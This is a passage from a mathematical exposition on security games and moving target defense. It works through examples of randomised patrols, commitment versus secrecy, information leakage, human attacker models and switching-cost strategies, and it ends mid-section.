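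A short proof follows from equations that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 and that Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, sets out. Let $v_n$ be the attacker's average gain per stage in a game of $n$ stages when both players play as well as they can. With $n+1$ stages to go, the attacker receives the gain from the present stage, $g$, followed by a total of $n v_n$ from the rest. If nothing carries over, $n v_n$ is the same whatever the players do now, so

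$$(n+1)\,v_{n+1} = \mathrm{val}(g + n v_n) = \mathrm{val}(g) + n v_n,$$

where $\mathrm{val}$ is the gain that the attacker can secure, and the defender can hold the attacker to, in a single stage. Adding the same number to every cell of a payoff table changes neither player's best choice. It follows that $v_1$, $v_2$ and all later averages equal $\mathrm{val}(g)$.

With two stages to go in the two-target game, for example, the last stage is worth 0.75 to the attacker. Adding this to each cell gives the attacker's total gains:

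| | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at target 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Guard at target 2 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

The two attacks are equally good when $0.75 + 3(1-p) = 0.75 + p$, which again gives $p = 3/4$. The total is 1.5, or 0.75 per stage.

The result holds only if the game stays the same. At Los Angeles airport, where each time slot had its own game, the best probabilities could differ between slots because the payoffs did. This variation depends on the time slot and does not require the defender to remember anything.

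### When the past matters

Varying the probabilities with the stage or the history can help once a fixed zero-sum game is changed to include switching costs or travel limits, effects that last beyond a stage, non-zero-sum payoffs, or new information. None of these changes guarantees a benefit.

**Switching costs and restricted moves.** Some moves may be impossible in one step. In *A Stackelberg Game and Markov Modeling of Moving Target Defense*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues give the example of a mobile app with four valid combinations of programming language and operating system, where the defender can't go directly from Objective-C on iOS to Java on Android. The defender therefore can't choose at random from all four combinations at every stage, and the probabilities have to depend on the current one. Switching costs can also make the best probabilities depend on the current configuration,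 but Tsodikovich and colleagues prove that they don't in the two-target game, where each player has only two actions. A defender who pays to switch in that game still does best either with a memoryless strategy or by never moving.

**Lasting effects.** Suppose a successful attack destroys its target, so the guard can then protect the surviving target permanently. With two stages left and both targets standing, the attacker can expect 0.75 from the last stage if the first attack fails and nothing if it succeeds. Attacking the first target is therefore worth $0.75p + 3(1-p)$, and attacking the second is worth $p + 0.75(1-p)$. These are equal when $p = 0.9$. With three stages left, the same calculation gives $p \approx 0.99$.

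While both targets survive, the best probability of guarding the first falls from 0.99 to 0.90 to 0.75 as the end approaches. Early on, the defender can leave the second target almost unguarded, because losing it frees the guard to protect the first for the rest of the game. A defender who used 0.75 with two stages to go would lose 1.31 in total instead of 0.975.

Lasting effects can make a predictable schedule the best strategy. Suppose an attack takes two consecutive stages at the same target and fails if the guard is there for either stage. A guard who strictly alternates between two targets then stops every attack, even though the attacker knows where the guard will be. No memoryless strategy can do this, because choosing the guard's position independently at each stage sometimes leaves a target open for two stages in a row. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* models a similar delay,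 in which the attacker gains nothing until an attack has had enough time to work against the current configuration.

In some games with lasting effects, a player needs to keep count of everything the opponent has done. Renault discusses one called the Big Match, which Gillette introduced in 1957. At each stage, one player chooses left or right and the other guesses which, scoring 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. A guess of "right" counts only for that stage, but the first time the guesser says "left", the score from that stage repeats at every later stage.

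The guesser can't do well by saying "left" with the same probability at every stage. If that probability is positive, the opponent can always choose right, and sooner or later a wrong guess will fix the score at 0. If it is zero, the opponent can always choose left, and every guess will be wrong. Varying the probability with the stage number doesn't solve the problem either. Blackwell and Ferguson proved in 1968 that the guesser can still secure an average as close to 1/2 as desired in any sufficiently long game, by saying "left" with probability $1/(m + M + 1)^2$. Here $m$ is the number of times the opponent has chosen right minus the number of times they have chosen left, and $M$ is a large constant. The opponent can hold the guesser to 1/2 with a memoryless strategy, tossing a fair coin at every stage.

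When payoffs are not zero-sum and both players want to avoid some outcomes, each can use the history of play to reward or punish the other. Laraki and Sorin note that such plans and threats create new equilibria.

A defender may not know at the start what the attacker can do. Suppose some attackers can reach only the first target. Against them, a guard who always stays at the first target loses nothing, while a guard placed at random with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 still loses 0.75 per stage. An attacker who can reach both targets reveals this by attacking the second. Laraki and Sorin describe this trade-off, in which using a private advantage also reveals it, as central to such games.

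The proof that 0.75 is the best possible result assumes an attacker who makes no mistakes, so a defender may do better against one who is predictable. If an attacker always strikes the first target, a defender who notices can guard it permanently and lose nothing, though a clever attacker might set up this pattern on purpose before switching to the second.

### Two meanings of "static"

Researchers use "static" for both fixed allocations and fixed probabilities. Cheng and colleagues contrast moving target defense with "static protection mechanisms", meaning fixed allocations. Sengupta and colleagues likewise call networks static when their services and configurations stay the same. Tsodikovich and colleagues, however, define a static strategy as one that uses the same mixed action at every stage. The draw with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 is static in their sense, although the guard moves in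 three stages out of eight on average.

A claim that a moving defense beats a "static" one can therefore mean that it beats the best fixed allocation or that it beats the best memoryless strategy. In the two-target game, replacing the best fixed allocation with the best memoryless strategy reduces the loss from 1 to 0.75, but switching from that to a history-dependent strategy doesn't reduce it further. To show whether a Markov strategy's benefit comes from moving at random or from taking the current configuration into account, an experiment has to compare it with a memoryless strategy as well as with a system that never changes.

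"Stationary" also has more than one meaning. Tsodikovich and colleagues use it for strategies that depend on the defender's previous action, which other researchers call Markov strategies. Renault calls a strategy stationary if it depends only on the current state of the game, and Markov if it may also depend on the stage number. In a game with a single state, such as the plain two-target game, a stationary strategy in Renault's sense is memoryless.

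Fixed probabilities also have practical advantages. Tsodikovich and colleagues point out that a defender with $n$ actions has to choose only $n - 1$ numbers for a memoryless strategy, compared with $n^2 - n$ for one that depends on the previous action. With ten targets and one guard, that is 9 numbers instead of 90. They add that some cybersecurity applications require the defender to use the same probabilities in every state, which rules out history-dependent strategies even where these would do better.

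## The argument for randomising, premise by premise

A guard placed at random beats one who never moves in the two-target game, but this depends on assumptions that real defenders don't always meet. The general argument for randomising has five premises:

- The defender cannot cover everything.
- The attacker learns the defender's strategy before attacking.
- The attacker does not see the current draw.
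- The attacker best-responds.
- The defender can draw at random and keeps to the result.

If all five premises hold, an attacker knows exactly which targets a fixed allocation leaves unprotected, but randomising the allocation means the attacker knows only how likely each target is to be unprotected.

### Too few guards

Randomising helps less as the number of guards grows. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (Guo, An and colleagues, 2017) describes a police station with three districts, A, B and C. The police lose 12 if an attacker hits A or B while it is unpatrolled, 2 if the attacker hits C while it is unpatrolled, and nothing if the district is patrolled. The attacker gains what the police lose.

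| Patrol units | Loss with the best fixed allocation | Best coverage of A, B and C | Loss with that coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.875, 0.875, 0.25 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |

Randomising reduces the police's expected loss by 6 with one unit and by 0.5 with two, but not at all with three. With one unit, district C gets no coverage, because the attacker prefers an even chance of gaining 12 to a certain gain of 2.

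Korzhyk and colleagues give a general formula for guards who can each cover any one target. If $E$ is the attacker's average gain from the best target, the coverage of target $k$ is

$$c_k = \frac{U_a^u(k) - E}{U_a^u(k) - U_a^c(k)},$$

or zero if the target would be worth less than $E$ even without a guard. The defender makes $E$ as low as possible, which means lowering it until the coverages add up to the number of guards. With two patrol units $E$ is 1.5, so district A gets $(12 - 1.5)/12 = 0.875$.

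A shortage of guards does not always make randomising worthwhile. In another example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker gets 2 from target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded, and gets 1 from target 2 if it is unguarded and 0 if it is guarded. A single guard should always stay at target 1. Any time spent at target 2 would raise the attacker's expected gain at target 1 above 1, and the attacker can't get more than 1 at target 2 even when it is unguarded.

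### Whether the attacker is watching

Randomising is meant for attackers who find out what the defender does. If an attacker always went for the most valuable target without checking the defenses, a permanent guard there would stop every attack. Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Moving Target Defense for Web Applications using Bayesian Stackelberg Games* that attackers can explore a public website at their leisure, so it is natural to assume that they learn its defenses, but this assumption is less obvious when the defenders are undercover guards.

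A defender who doesn't know whether the attacker is watching has to choose between the best commitment and a Nash equilibrium strategy. If the attacker can attack only one target, the best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy whenever a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. Korzhyk and colleagues call this condition "subsets of schedules are schedules".

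They first show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimise the attacker's best payoff. They then show that the best commitment minimises it too. Suppose it did not. The defender could start from a strategy that does, then remove some coverage from the targets the attacker liked best under the original commitment, until those targets were slightly better for the attacker than all the others. The attacker would still choose among them, but each would have more coverage than under the original commitment. The defender would therefore be better off, so the original commitment could not have been the best. Removing coverage from some targets and not others is possible only if guards can cover part of a group.

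If a security game with one attack has several Nash equilibria, the defender doesn't need to guess which one the attacker has in mind, because any Nash strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any Nash strategy for the attacker.

The result can fail when guards have to cover fixed groups of targets, as air marshals do when they fly out and back. In an example from Korzhyk and colleagues, one guard covers either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4.

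| Target | Defender's payoff if covered, uncovered | Attacker's payoff if covered, uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 9 | 2, 5 |
| 2 | −2, −3 | 3, 4 |
| 3 or 4 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

The defender wants the attacker to choose target 1. The best commitment is to cover each pair half the time, which makes targets 1 and 2 equally attractive. The attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor, and the defender averages 9.5. If the attacker isn't watching, the defender has no reason to follow this plan, because nobody will attack targets 3 and 4. The defender's only Nash equilibrium strategy is then to always cover targets 1 and 2. The attacker hits target 2, and the defender gets −2.

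In this game, one of the two possible mistakes hurts the defender much more than the other. If the attacker isn't watching and expects targets 1 and 2 to be guarded, a defender who uses the best commitment averages −2.5 instead of −2. If the attacker is watching, a defender who uses the Nash strategy gets −2 instead of 9.5. The dilemma would disappear if the guard could cover target 2 alone. Covering both targets two thirds of the time and only target 2 the rest of the time would then be a Nash strategy, and it would give a defender who commits to it about 9.67.

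The result can also fail when the attacker hits several targets at once. Korzhyk and colleagues describe a game in which the defender loses 11 if target 1 is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is guarded, so guarding it helps very little. For each of the other two targets, the defender loses 3 if it is attacked while unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. When the attacker hits two targets, the defender can deter an attack on target 1 by visibly committing to guard it two thirds of the time, and then loses 5 on average. If the attacker isn't watching, the commitment has no deterrent effect, so the Nash strategy leaves target 1 unguarded and the defender loses 12.5 on average.

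To see how common these failures are, Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many settings. With one attack and guards who had to cover fixed groups of targets, the best commitment generally failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and the failures disappeared as the number of available groups grew. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed much more often. Planning for an attacker who watches is therefore a safe default against a single attack, but not against several at once.

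### What commitment adds

When the best commitment is also a Nash strategy, committing can still raise the defender's payoff, because it changes where the attacker strikes. Suppose the police station has two units and gains 8 from catching an attacker in district C, with everything else unchanged. The best coverage of A, B and C is still 0.875, 0.875 and 0.25, and each district is still worth 1.5 to the attacker. An attack on C now gives the police 0.5 on average, while an attack on A or B gives them −1.5.

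If the police commit to this coverage, they can make C very slightly more attractive and get almost 0.5. If both sides choose at the same time, the attacker strikes A and B with probability 0.3125 each and C with probability 0.375, and the police average −0.75. The coverage is the same, so the whole difference of 1.25 comes from steering the attacker to C, which would gain the police nothing in a zero-sum game.

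### The case for secrecy

Guo and colleagues argue that a defender can sometimes do better by hiding its strength than by announcing its strategy. In their original example, the police gain nothing from catching an attacker. The station has one unit on some days and two on others, with equal probability. The attacker knows this but not how many units the station has that day. On days with two units, the police can put one in plain clothes.

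If the police reveal both units and commit, they lose 1.5 on average on those days. If they always hide one instead, the attacker sees a single unit every day and can't tell whether there is another. The police still divide their unit evenly between A and B on days with one, and cover both targets completely on days with two. An attack on A or B is therefore worth $12 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 3$ on average, more than the 2 available at C. So the attacker keeps attacking A or B, and the police lose nothing on days with two units.

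Secrecy is risky, though. If the attacker finds out about the hidden unit, the police have left C open and lose 2, more than the 1.5 they would have lost by revealing both units and randomising. Secrecy is also worse than committing if the police gain 8 from catching an attacker in C. They then get 0.5 by committing, while hiding a unit still gets them 0 because the attacker never goes to C.

Guo and colleagues proved that hiding the number of guards is at least as good for the defender as commitment in every zero-sum game of this kind. An attacker who doesn't know the number must respond to an average of the possibilities, and the defender loses nothing by not committing. The researchers also generated random games with 20 targets and one to eight guards, varying a parameter that is 1 when the game is zero-sum and 0 when the players' payoffs are unrelated. Secrecy gave the defender a higher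 average payoff than commitment only when the parameter was above about 0.93.

This case for secrecy is narrower than it may seem. Guo and colleagues suggest that many real security problems are close enough to zero-sum to explain the use of plainclothes police, but a small departure from zero-sum is enough to reverse the result. The defender also keeps randomising on days with one unit. The police hide the number of guards, but the attacker can still work out the probabilities by reasoning about what the police would do.

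### When the draw leaks

Random protection fails if the attacker sees each draw before striking. In the two-target game, the defender then loses 1.5 per stage instead of 0.75. Always guarding the first target would limit the loss to 1, so a defender who can't keep the draw secret would do better not to randomise.

An attacker usually sees only part of the draw. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies a zero-sum game with four targets and two guards. The defender receives 1 if an attack on target 1 or 2 meets a guard and −2 if it doesn't. For targets 3 and 4, the payoffs are 2 and −1. The defender does best by guarding each of the first two targets with probability 2/3 and each of the others with probability 1/3, which gives an average payoff of 0 wherever the attacker strikes.

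The defender can achieve these coverages in many ways. The simplest is to guard targets 1 and 2 together two thirds of the time and targets 3 and 4 together the rest of the time. But an attacker who can see whether target 1 has a guard knows where both guards are, and the defender's payoff falls to −4/3. Xu and colleagues also spread the same coverages over all six pairs of targets, so that seeing a guard at target 1 reveals less about where the other guard is. This raises the payoff to −8/9.

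If the defender knows that target 1 is the one that leaks, the best strategy is to guard it all the time and move only the other guard. The attacker learns nothing from watching a target that always has a guard, and the defender gets −1/3. The same strategy does badly if the leak is somewhere else, as the defender's average payoffs show:

| How the defender draws | No leak | Target 1 leaks | Target 3 leaks |
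|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed pairs | 0 | −1.33 | −1.33 |
| All six pairs | 0 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| Always guard target 1, move the other guard | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1.22 |

An attacker could exploit this by spreading a false rumor that someone is watching target 1. Xu, Dughmi and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating the Curse of Correlation in Security Games by Entropy Maximization*, give this as one reason not to tailor a strategy to a particular leak. They recommend keeping the best coverages and choosing the most unpredictable way to achieve them, which means maximising the entropy

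$$-\sum_S p_S \log p_S,$$

where $p_S$ is the probability of allocation $S$. Measured in bits, the draw from two fixed pairs has an entropy of 0.92. The draw from all six pairs has 2.34, which is almost the maximum for these coverages.

Common algorithms instead save computing time by mixing only a few allocations. In an example from Xu and colleagues, two rangers patrol four areas of a park in the morning, at noon and in the afternoon, choosing at random among three complete schedules. A poacher who watches one area in the morning can always identify an area that will have no ranger in the afternoon. Each area is covered with the probability the defender wanted, but that probability only describes what an attacker knows before observing any patrols.

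Drawing from more allocations can't remove the problem completely. Xu and colleagues prove that when the defender uses every guard, watching any target that is guarded only some of the time reveals something, on average, about the other targets. This happens because a guard seen in one place can't be somewhere else.

### Attackers who make mistakes

In a zero-sum game, an attacker's mistakes can't hurt a defender who uses the best strategy. In other games they can, because a target that is slightly worse for the attacker may be much worse for the defender.

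A defender can also try to take advantage of the attacker's mistakes. Suppose the attacker in the two-target game follows the quantal response model with $\lambda = 1$, favoring the better target without always choosing it. The defender's best coverage of the first target rises from 0.75 to 0.88, and the average loss falls from 0.75 to 0.69. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the value the Coast Guard used in Boston, the best coverage is 0.84 and the average loss is 0.71. The defender can leave the second target less protected because the attacker will sometimes strike the first one anyway. But if the attacker is perfectly rational, a coverage of 0.88 leads to a loss of 0.88 per stage. Choosing that coverage could therefore reduce the defender's loss by 0.06 or increase it by 0.13.

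Researchers have used an online game modeled on Los Angeles airport to study the mistakes people actually make. Players choose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that guards protect three of them. They see the probability that each gate is guarded, the reward for a successful attack and the penalty for being caught. *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games* (Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2013) uses the game to compare several models of how people choose.

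One of the new models was prospect theory, in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains. With typical values for the theory, a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases. One gate in the game had a coverage of 0.59, a reward of 8 and a penalty of 3, so attacking it gained 1.51 on average. To someone who feels losses this strongly, this attack looks like a loss even if they judge the probabilities correctly. Yang and colleagues found that the new models fitted players' choices better than perfect rationality did. A defender strategy based on quantal response also earned more than the best earlier strategy for defending against human attackers.

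Quantal response was then outperformed by MATCH, a method that limits the damage from attackers' mistakes rather than trying to predict them. When the attacker picks a worse target, MATCH ensures that the defender loses no more than a fixed multiple of what the attacker loses. This result raised the question of whether modeling human attackers was worth the effort.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered that it was, after experiments in which 547 people played 11,102 games. They kept the idea that people choose better targets more often, but replaced the attacker's average payoff with a simple weighted sum. The probability of attacking gate $k$ is proportional to

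$$e^{-9.85\,c_k + 0.37\,R_k + 0.15\,P_k},$$

where $R_k$ is the reward and $P_k$ the penalty, written as a negative number. They estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people. By these estimates, ten extra percentage points of coverage put players off as much as losing 2.7 points of reward. A rational attacker would care more about coverage at gates where more was at stake, but in this model it has the same effect everywhere.

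The new model's predictions were statistically consistent with players' choices in 51% of the payoff structures tested, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response. The defender strategy based on it did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 payoff structures and significantly worse in one. Against the strongest improved version of MATCH, which used the same weighted sum, it did significantly better in five and significantly worse in three. Nguyen and colleagues also tested people who had served in an Israeli military intelligence unit. They played more rationally than the online workers, but the new strategy still did better against them than one designed for a perfectly rational attacker.

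These experiments strongly support allowing for human error, but they give less support to any particular formula. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games* reports that the weighted-sum model also outperformed ordinary quantal response for opportunistic crime, but that people in that setting misjudged probabilities in a way that contradicted prospect theory. Players in the airport game also saw the exact coverage on screen, which few real attackers could do.

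### Drawing at random and keeping to the result

A defender can choose the right probabilities and still be predictable. Most computer programs calculate "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed, and anyone who has the program and the seed can reproduce them. If the defender uses the time of day in seconds as the seed, there are only 86,400 possibilities. An attacker who knows the program can try them all and discard those that don't match where the guard has been. In the two-target game, between twenty and thirty sightings would usually leave only the right seed. The attacker would then know every later draw in advance, with the same result as a complete leak. Defenders can avoid this by using a cryptographic generator with a secret seed that nobody can guess.

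Staff can also lose the benefit of a good draw by ignoring it. Suppose the guard in the two-target game skips the draw in one stage out of five and goes to a favorite target instead, and the attacker knows how often this happens but not when. If the favorite is the first target, its coverage rises to 0.8 and the defender loses 0.8 per stage instead of 0.75. If the favorite is the second target, the first target's coverage falls to 0.6 and the defender loses 1.2 per stage. A guard who goes to the second target out of habit in more than one stage in nine does worse than one who never leaves the first target.

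Some draws also look like mistakes to the people who have to carry them out. In the game where one guard covers pairs of targets, the best commitment sends the guard to targets 3 and 4 half the time, although nobody ever attacks them. These trips keep target 1 attractive to the attacker, but a manager might reasonably think they are a waste and cancel them. Once the attacker noticed, the attacks would move from target 1 to target 2, and the defender's payoff would fall from 9.5 to −2.

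### Does random protection only displace attacks?

A common objection to random protection is that it only moves attacks from one place to another. This is true in the basic model, where the attacker strikes exactly once per stage whatever the defender does. But protection can still reduce the loss from each attack. When the police in the three-district example permanently cover A and B, every attack moves to C, and the loss per attack falls from 12 to 2.

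Random protection may also reduce the number of attacks if attacking uses up the attacker's resources. Suppose each attack in the two-target game uses resources worth 0.8 to the attacker. A guard who never moves leaves a gain of 1, so attacking is still worthwhile. The best random strategy leaves a gain of only 0.75, so a rational attacker does not attack. If the resources were worth 0.5, the attacker would attack at every stage in both cases, and randomising would reduce only the damage.

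The objection has more force when attackers can move to targets that belong to someone else. Suppose an attacker could gain 0.9 per stage at a nearby railway station. Random protection at the original targets would send the attacker there, whereas a permanent guard would not. If the public loses what the attacker gains, it is still better off, losing 0.9 instead of 1. If the public loses 2 from an attack on the station, it is worse off, even though the original defender's losses have fallen to zero. Including the station as another target when calculating the coverages solves this problem, but requires the two defenders to plan together.

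## Switching costs and what the attacker learns from the previous stage

At a single stage, coverage is all the players need to know about where the guard will be. Over many stages, coverage leaves out how often the guard moves, which affects the defender's switching costs and how much an attacker can infer from the guard's last position.

### Equal frequencies, unequal losses

In the two-target game, an unguarded hit costs 3 at the first target and 1 at the second. Suppose the guard leaves the first target with probability 1/12 and the second with probability 1/4. In the long run, departures from the two targets must balance, so if the guard spends a fraction $f$ of the stages at the first target,

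$$\tfrac{1}{12} f = \tfrac{1}{4}(1 - f), \qquad f = \tfrac{3}{4}.$$

Drawing independently at each stage with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 gives the same long-run frequencies. An attacker who knows only these frequencies gains 0.75 on average from either target under either strategy.

As with any guard who tends to stay put, an attacker who saw the last stage does better by striking the other target. This gains 11/12 on average after the guard was at the first target and $3 \times 3/4 = 2.25$ after the guard was at the second, so the overall average is

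$$\tfrac{3}{4} \cdot \tfrac{11}{12} + \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 2.25 = 1.25.$$

| Strategy | Moves per stage | Loss if the attacker knows only the frequencies | Loss if the attacker saw the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leave with probability 1/12 or 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Always at target 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that each move costs the defender $c$. The fresh draw costs $0.75 + 0.375c$ per stage in total, and staying at the first target costs 1. These are equal when

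$$c = \frac{1 - 0.75}{0.375} = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The defender should choose the guard's target at random again at every stage if switching costs less than this, and should keep the guard at the first target if it costs more. Moving the guard only rarely gives the defender a loss of $1.25 + 0.125c$, which is worse than never moving it, whatever the switching cost $c$.

A compromise between the two doesn't help. If the defender still draws independently at each stage but raises the coverage of the first target to $p$, the total is $p + 2p(1-p)c$. This expression is concave in $p$, so its minimum between $p = 3/4$ and $p = 1$ is at one of the ends. The theorem from Tsodikovich and colleagues for games in which each player has two actions shows that strategies that depend on the guard's last position don't help either.

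If attackers can't see the previous stage, however, the guard who seldom moves costs 0.875 per stage when $c = 1$, compared with 1.125 for the fresh draw and 1 for staying put. But an attacker in this game learns where the guard was from the result of the attack, so this saving requires something like a new attacker at each stage who knows nothing about the previous one.

### More than two options

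With three or more options, the best strategy can depend on the current one. In the game where a defender hides in one of three places and loses 1, 2 or 3 if found, Tsodikovich and colleagues work out what happens as the cost of a move rises:

| Cost per move | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Below 0.71 | The same fresh draw as when moves are free |
| 0.71 to 0.78 | From the safest place, stay with probability 2/3 or move to the middle one; from the other two, use the fresh draw |
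| Above 0.78 | Always hide in the safest place |

The defender first stops moving directly from the safest place to the most dangerous one. Even in the middle range, restricting the defender to memoryless strategies increases the loss per stage by less than 0.006, so strategies with memory are hardly worth the extra complexity here.

Letting the next configuration depend on the current one can matter much more when switching costs vary. In another of their examples, the defender has four configurations arranged in a ring. One attack works against the first and third, and another works against the second and fourth. Moving one place clockwise is free, but any other switch costs $c$. A defender who stays or moves clockwise with equal probability at every stage loses 0.5 per stage and never incurs a switching cost. Any memoryless strategy that uses more than one configuration sometimes requires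 a switch that isn't free, so this Markov strategy is better for every positive $c$.

Tsodikovich and colleagues also prove that, among strategies that depend on the current option, the best one changes at only a finite number of values of $c$, so the defender needs to know only which range the cost is in. If no switch is free, the defender should never move once the cost is high enough.

### A web application with four configurations

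In real systems, some switches usually cost more than others. For *A Game Theoretic Approach to Strategy Generation for Moving Target Defense*, Sengupta, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2017) built a web application that could run in PHP or Python, with a MySQL or PostgreSQL database. Security experts rated the cost of each switch from 0 to 10, with the same cost in both directions. Changing the language mostly means sending traffic to another server, while changing the database means restructuring and copying the data.

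| What changes | Switch | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | Between PHP and Python, with either database | 2 |
| Database only | Between MySQL and PostgreSQL, staying with Python | 5 |
| Database only | Between MySQL and PostgreSQL, staying with PHP | 6 |
| Both | Between Python with MySQL and PHP with PostgreSQL | 9 |
| Both | Between PHP with MySQL and Python with PostgreSQL | 10 |

The model is a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a strategy without knowing which type of attacker will respond, only how likely each type is. There are three types: a "script kiddie" with basic skills (probability 0.15), a database specialist (0.35) and a general hacker (0.5). Each can use the published vulnerabilities that match their skills, and the researchers took the payoffs from standard severity scores. If $x_i$ is the probability of configuration $i$, the defender maximises

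$$\text{expected security payoff} - \beta \sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\, x_i x_j,$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the cost of switching from $i$ to $j$ and $\beta$ is the weight the defender gives to these costs.

The best strategy was to use the two PostgreSQL configurations half the time each. Its security payoff was −3.25, compared with −5 for choosing uniformly among all four configurations. Switching between the two PostgreSQL configurations also has one of the two lowest switching costs, so the strategy remained the best for every $\beta$ from 0 to 1. Its switching cost averages 1 per stage, compared with 4.25 for the uniform draw. The strategy also held up better than the uniform draw under different probabilities of the attacker types, although underestimating the share of script kiddies could still lead to significant losses.

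To check that their program took switching costs into account, Sengupta and colleagues raised the cost of switching between the two PostgreSQL configurations from 2 to 10. Once $\beta$ reached 0.4, the program returned the uniform draw. This can't be right, because the uniform draw still has the worse security payoff, and its average switching cost is now 5.25, compared with 5 for the PostgreSQL pair. The error occurs because the program only approximates the products $x_i x_j$, since using their exact values would make the problem too hard to solve.

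The approximation replaces each product with a variable $w_{ij}$, the share of stages at which the defender goes from $i$ to $j$. The published constraints require these shares to be consistent with the frequencies $x_i$, but a defender who never switches also satisfies them, with $w_{ii} = x_i$ and all the other shares zero. The program can therefore give the defender the security of a random draw at no switching cost. This is the same mistake as judging the two-target guard by frequencies alone. The reported strategies change with $\beta$, however, so the program the researchers ran may have had a further restriction.

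Even the exact formula is correct only for a memoryless strategy, since $x_i x_j$ is the probability of going from $i$ to $j$ when the defender ignores the current configuration. Sengupta and colleagues recognise that their strategy becomes suboptimal after the first round, and suggest solving the problem again at every stage given the current configuration. The expected switching cost from configuration $i$ is then $\sum_j c_{ij} x_j$, which is easy to handle.

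The weakness of solving again at each stage is that it looks only one move ahead. In the two-target game, the defender counts the switching cost of leaving the first target but not of returning to it. The defender therefore keeps using the fresh draw until $c$ reaches 1, although staying put is better from $c = 2/3$ upwards. At $c = 0.8$, the defender loses 1.05 per stage instead of 1.

### Choosing the transition probabilities

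Feng and colleagues avoid both problems by making the transition probabilities the defender's strategy. For every pair of configurations, the defender chooses $p_{ss'}$, the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Two sets of transition probabilities can have the same long-run frequencies but different switching costs, and this model distinguishes between them.

At each turn, the defender switches or stays and the attacker prepares an attack on one configuration. If the attack matches the new configuration, the defender loses 1. The attacker knows the strategy and always knows the previous configuration, even after a failed attack, so the best response is to attack the most probable next configuration. The defender's expected cost for the turn is therefore

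$$\max_{s'} p_{ss'} + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}\, c_{ss'}.$$

The defender wants to minimise the total over all turns, with a cost $t$ turns ahead multiplied by $\alpha^t$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This is a Markov decision process, a problem in which each choice has an immediate cost and also affects the situation in which the next choice is made. If $C^*(s)$ is the lowest possible total starting from configuration $s$, then

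$$C^*(s) = \min_{p}\Big[\max_{s'} p_{ss'} + \sum_{s'} p_{ss'}\,\theta_{s'}\Big], \qquad \theta_{s'} = c_{ss'} + \alpha\, C^*(s').$$

Here $\theta_{s'}$ is the cost of continuing through $s'$, which includes the switch and everything that follows it, but not the risk of an attack this turn.

Feng and colleagues proved that the defender should choose uniformly among the $k$ configurations with the lowest $\theta$. The attacker's gain depends only on the largest probability the defender assigns to any configuration. If the defender caps this probability at $m$, the plan with the lowest total cost gives $m$ to the configuration with the lowest $\theta$, then $m$ to the next, and so on until the probability runs out. The total cost is linear in $m$ between 1/2 and 1, between 1/3 and 1/2, and between each later pair of fractions. The best $m$ is therefore one of the fractions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so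 on, and $m = 1/k$ gives the uniform choice among $k$ configurations.

To find $k$, the defender starts with the cheapest configuration and keeps adding the next cheapest as long as its $\theta$ is no higher than the current total,

$$\frac{1 + \theta_1 + \dots + \theta_k}{k}.$$

The mobile app with four valid configurations shows how this works. In the cost table that Feng and colleagues give for it, going from JavaScript on Android to Java on Android costs 0.4, to JavaScript on iOS 0.5, and to Objective-C on iOS 1.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the four values of $\theta$ from JavaScript on Android are 0.67 for staying, then 1.09, 1.26 and 2.15. Staying for certain costs 1.67 in total. Adding Java on Android lowers this to 1.38, and adding JavaScript on iOS lowers it to 1.34. Objective-C on iOS would raise it, so the defender leaves it out. The same calculation for every configuration gives this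 plan:

| Current configuration | Next configuration, each equally likely |
|---|---|
| Objective-C on iOS | Same again, or JavaScript on iOS |
| JavaScript on iOS | Same again, or JavaScript on Android |
| JavaScript on Android | Same again, Java on Android, or JavaScript on iOS |
| Java on Android | Same again, or JavaScript on Android |

Once the app leaves Objective-C on iOS, it never returns, although two of the other configurations allow a direct switch back.

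The theorem also saves a lot of computing, because the program only has to sort the alternatives for each configuration. Eldosouky, Saad and Niyato (2016), in *Single Controller Stochastic Games for Optimized Moving Target Defense*, study a similar problem without such a shortcut. A wireless base station keeps changing its encryption technique and key, and only the station's choices affect which combination comes next. The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium instead of the best commitment, and its method lists every rule that assigns a single next combination to each current one. There are 256 such rules for four combinations and about 387 million for nine.

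### When all switches cost the same

Suppose each configuration allows a switch to $K$ others, every switch costs $c$, and staying is free. Feng and colleagues show that the lowest total cost is

$$C(K) = \frac{1 + Kc}{(1-\alpha)(1+K)} \quad \text{if } c \le 1, \qquad C(K) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha} \quad \text{if } c > 1.$$

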